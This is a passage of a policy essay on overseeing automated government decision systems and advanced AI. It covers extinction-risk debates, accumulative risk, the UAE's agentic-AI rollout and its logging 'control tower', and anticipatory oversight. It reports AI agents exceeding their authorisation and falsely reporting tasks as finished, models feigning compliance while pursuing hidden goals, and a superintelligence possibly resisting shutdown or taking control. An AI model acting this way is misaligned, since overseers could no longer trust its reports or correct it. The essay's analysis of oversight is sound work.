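Waiting could also avoid waste. An agency that hires 1,000 reviewers for a model it will replace in two years may train them to catch errors the next model doesn't make. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study also supports waiting, since it predicted that people would add almost nothing to the accuracy of a mid-2026 model.

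This is a good reason not to build up a large permanent staff of reviewers, but a much weaker reason to put off measuring errors, which costs little. Suppose an agency uses a system that makes 10 million decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and expects to have a far better system in two years. If the agency waited, it would let through 200,000 wrong decisions. If six auditors found the cause of a quarter of the errors at the start, correcting it would prevent 50,000 of them. The agency could also use the auditors' figures to check whether the new system was better.

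Premise 6 is too strong as worded, because waiting can save money on reviewers and on rules that soon go out of date. It is more convincing for audits, appeals and the power to stop a system, which an agency will need whatever software it buys next.

### Present harm and talk of extinction

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, argues in *Unmasking AI* (2023) that a system can cause a death without being superintelligent, for example if a false match sends armed police after the wrong person. She also objects that ranking hypothetical disasters above existing harms draws money and legislators' attention away from people whom AI already hurts. The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the promise of human-level AI to dismiss present faults as temporary and to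 resist regulation.

Someone who fears extinction can accept nearly all of this. A present harm can still be smaller than a possible future one, and a prediction can be true even if a company profits from it. But to support premise 6, Buolamwini only needs to show that present harm is serious enough to act on, not that it is greater than the future harm.

In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants more than catastrophe did.

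A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. Colorado narrowed its AI law in 2026 while other states were regulating frontier developers, which fits Buolamwini's fear. But businesses had opposed the Colorado law from the beginning, so the interest in frontier models may not have caused the change.

Critch and Russell reject a sharp division between harm to individuals and threats to humanity's survival. They count harm to individuals as "societal-scale" once it is widespread enough, which would probably include Robodebt, and they think racism and misinformation weaken humanity's ability to survive. But calling a benefits scandal societal-scale does not show that it makes extinction more likely. That would require an explanation of how small harms could grow into very large ones.

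### Small disruptions that compound

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Most writers on the subject imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligence taking control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a second, "accumulative" path, on which many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a further shock causes a collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

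Her thought experiment takes place in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals control networks of insecure household devices, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust obstructs the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

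Automated decision systems contribute to Kasirzadeh's scenario mostly through discriminatory profiling and the loss of trust in institutions. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that such harm can bring down a government, but the Dutch state survived, and the scenario requires much more to go wrong. She gives no probability for it. An attack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse, and that is also the kind of catastrophe that worries people who prioritize the most capable systems.

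Kasirzadeh replies to two objections. The first is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to become a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption travels fast, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to look for early warning signs, and suggests testing her idea with computer simulations. Without such tests, the accumulative path is possible, but we don't know how likely it is.

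Her practical proposal is useful even if no collapse is coming. Bodies in different sectors would monitor AI's effects and share their data, while a central authority controlled the development of the most advanced systems. Regulators of welfare, credit and employment might then discover that the same people were losing benefits, loans and interviews because of one false record. None of these regulators could have seen that from its own data.

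*TASRA* contains a smaller story about self-reinforcing harm. Employers use software to predict which applicants will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't get work, and some begin to steal. The police use the same software to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the software learns from those arrests.

An ordinary accuracy check could make this system look good. If 50 of every 1,000 rejected applicants would have been arrested had they found work, and unemployment raises that number to 100, the software's predictions come true twice as often because its rejections kept people out of work. An auditor could detect this by comparing rejected applicants with similar people who were hired anyway. The story is fiction, but the only technology it requires is a scoring model that several institutions share.

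### Handing over decisions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes a different way people could lose control. In this scenario, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people give them most decisions. The systems also gain influence over decisions nobody gave them, because they are good at manipulating situations. People then lose control of the future, and it goes badly by human standards.

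The main counterargument, according to AI Impacts, is that people don't generally lose power by owning software far superior to them. A driver who follows satellite navigation still chooses where to go. But she keeps that control only as long as she can change the destination, or turn the navigation off and find her own way.

Critch and Russell's story of a "production web" describes how competition could remove that choice. Companies managed by software grow faster than those with human managers, and they prefer to trade with one another. People eventually depend on these companies for basic needs and can't shut them down, even when they start using up farmland and drinking water. The change is so gradual that people fail to agree on when to intervene.

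A welfare office has no competitor, so this story fits companies better than governments. But a tight budget can have a similar effect. An agency that saves money by laying off its caseworkers may become unable to take decisions back long before anything like a production web exists.

The staff who stay can also lose skill. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

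Losing a skill is often harmless. Few bank clerks can still add long columns of figures by hand, but this matters little because calculators are reliable and easy to replace. It would matter more if a benefits agency's staff forgot how to decide claims, but the agency can keep them in practice by having them decide a random 5% of claims without the system's advice. With a million claims a year and half an hour for each, that would take 25,000 hours, or about 16 full-time staff. If the system had to stop, the agency would need about 300 more people to decide the other 950,000 claims, and those 16 could help train them. The agency could also regularly compare the staff's decisions with the software's.

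### Knowing when to start

A government that waits to set up oversight needs to know when to stop waiting. Kasirzadeh leaves open where her critical thresholds lie, and in the production web scenario people notice the turning point too late. Institutions also take years to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's main duties for hiring and credit systems will apply more than six and a half years later. A government that needs that long would have to start well before the threshold, without knowing when it will be reached.

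Superintelligence may also be a century away or never arrive, and if it never arrives, money spent preparing for its dangers will have been wasted. Auditing a benefits system carries less of this risk, because it helps claimants in the meantime.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), Tosin Adewumi, Lama Alkhaled and colleagues argue that people should not hand over full control to AI even at some future date, because several of the reasons against it will always apply. They list three levels of autonomy: pursuing objectives that people set, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing new objectives. They call a system "fully autonomous" if it reaches the third level and lacks responsible human oversight. A benefit formula that follows the government's rules would not meet this definition, even if it decided for millions of people and nobody checked it. Their argument therefore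 supports permanent oversight of advanced AI, but the case for overseeing the formula has to rest on its effects on claimants.

### Half a government's services on agents

AI agents fall between today's scoring models and superintelligence. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers and other senior officials partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. The government promised to assess performance and impact continuously, but its official statement did not mention appeals or human review of individual decisions.

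In May the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses and put each minister in charge of a team, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The cabinet also plans to train 80,000 federal employees. The first four agents, launched two days later, were more modest than the April announcement. One supports procurement teams, one gives customer service staff information, one handles technical support and one helps with tax audits, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM.

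By November the target was less demanding. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives it as "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of the government's operations, services and procedures. An agent that drafts a letter for an official to check might count towards that goal. Mohamed Roushdy, an information officer at a finance company, had earlier told Computer Weekly, in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, that he thought 50% was achievable if it meant services that AI assists, but that trust and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

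The November strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90% and to halve the time operations take. WAM gives no starting figure for accuracy, so it is unclear what a 90% improvement would mean. It also doesn't report how many services agents already run. An agent called Mira, due in March 2027, will let people use government services in their own words. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that outside partners have been joining the government's shared AI programme.

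The UAE government has built some institutional oversight. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that every federal AI agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions and reasoning, and that people and other AI systems continuously audit the logs. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said that officials assessed all government services before setting the target, judged that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, and excluded the rest because a mistake would be too risky. Even a government in a hurry therefore considered the effects of an error as well as AI's capability.

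What the control tower can show depends on what it records. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a list of actions alone can't establish whether a person could have intervened. A log might show that an agent stopped a payment at 14:03 and had permission to do so. To show that an official could have kept the agent from stopping the payment, the log would also need to record who had the authority to override the agent and how much time that person had to act. Janssen has proposed an experiment to test this with expert panels but has not yet reported results.

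### Limits fixed before an agent acts

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 claims a week and takes 40 steps on each. If officials spent 30 seconds reviewing every step, they would need more than 3,300 hours a week, and the agency would have little reason to use an agent. Reading only weekly totals takes far less time, but officials may not notice a harmful pattern until the agent has already refused people.

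*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that people do more of the oversight before the agent acts. The person responsible for the agent first writes down the rules and values it must follow and when it must stop and ask. After the agent has acted within those limits, she compares what it did with what she wrote and revises the limits for the next round.

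A benefits agency might let an agent approve claims and ask employers for payslips, but forbid it to refuse anyone. It could also require the agent to stop whenever two income records disagree. If 3% of the 10,000 weekly claims were sent to an official under these rules and each took half an hour, officials would spend 150 hours a week on them.

Baum and colleagues show where this can fail with the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and turns down low-priority meetings. Each refusal looks reasonable, but over several weeks the agent cuts a student off from supervision because nobody told it to treat supervision differently. A benefits official could just as easily forget to list an exception for a claimant who misses appointments because she is hiding from a violent partner. Checking afterwards helps later claimants, but by then she has already lost her money.

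An agent may also ignore its limits. In 2026, AI companies' agents exceeded their authorisation in several incidents, including one on an Australian Medicare portal. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks when the records showed they had not. Written instructions are therefore a weak safeguard on their own. An agency that wants no automated refusals should give the agent an account that can't issue them.

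When harm occurs despite reasonable limits, Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set them must still explain and justify what happened, even if she is not to blame. The provider must answer if the agent's design made the limits ineffective. These duties address part of the accountability gap, but an explanation does not compensate the claimant. They add that if current technology can't make an agent keep to its limits, or let people inspect and correct what it does, nobody should use the agent for high-risk work yet. A ministry that has to move half its services in two years would struggle to follow that advice.

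### Decisions nobody can evaluate

Some of today's oversight would still work on a system far more intelligent than its auditors. An auditor with a claimant's payslips can check whether she had earnings in March without understanding how the system reached its answer. An appeal in which she produces a missing document would work for the same reason.

Many important decisions have no such check. A superintelligence might advise a government to close 40 hospitals to save more lives over 30 years, for reasons no official could follow. Even after 30 years, officials would not know how many people would have died if the hospitals had stayed open.

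AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Every applicant can give a good interview, and the child can't tell which of them has his interests at heart. An auditor would face the same problem with a system that behaved well only during tests. Adewumi and colleagues cite research by Greenblatt and colleagues in which some models appeared to comply while secretly pursuing other goals. Checking a random sample of real decisions makes such behavior harder to hide, but only for decisions that someone can check.

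A rule that lets people suspend a scoring model would also need to change for a superintelligence. A scoring model does nothing to prevent people from turning it off, but a superintelligence might resist, and the rule would then be of little use without technical means to enforce it.

Experience with simpler systems would give a government trained auditors, legal powers and a habit of demanding evidence before it delegates a decision. It could also make officials overconfident. A ministry that had audited its benefits software successfully for ten years might take this as proof that it could control a superintelligence. Green similarly objects that human review today can make an unsafe system look safe enough to adopt. The UAE's officials kept agents out of 30% of services before any agent had made a mistake there, and a government could likewise refuse to delegate decisions that nobody could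 check.
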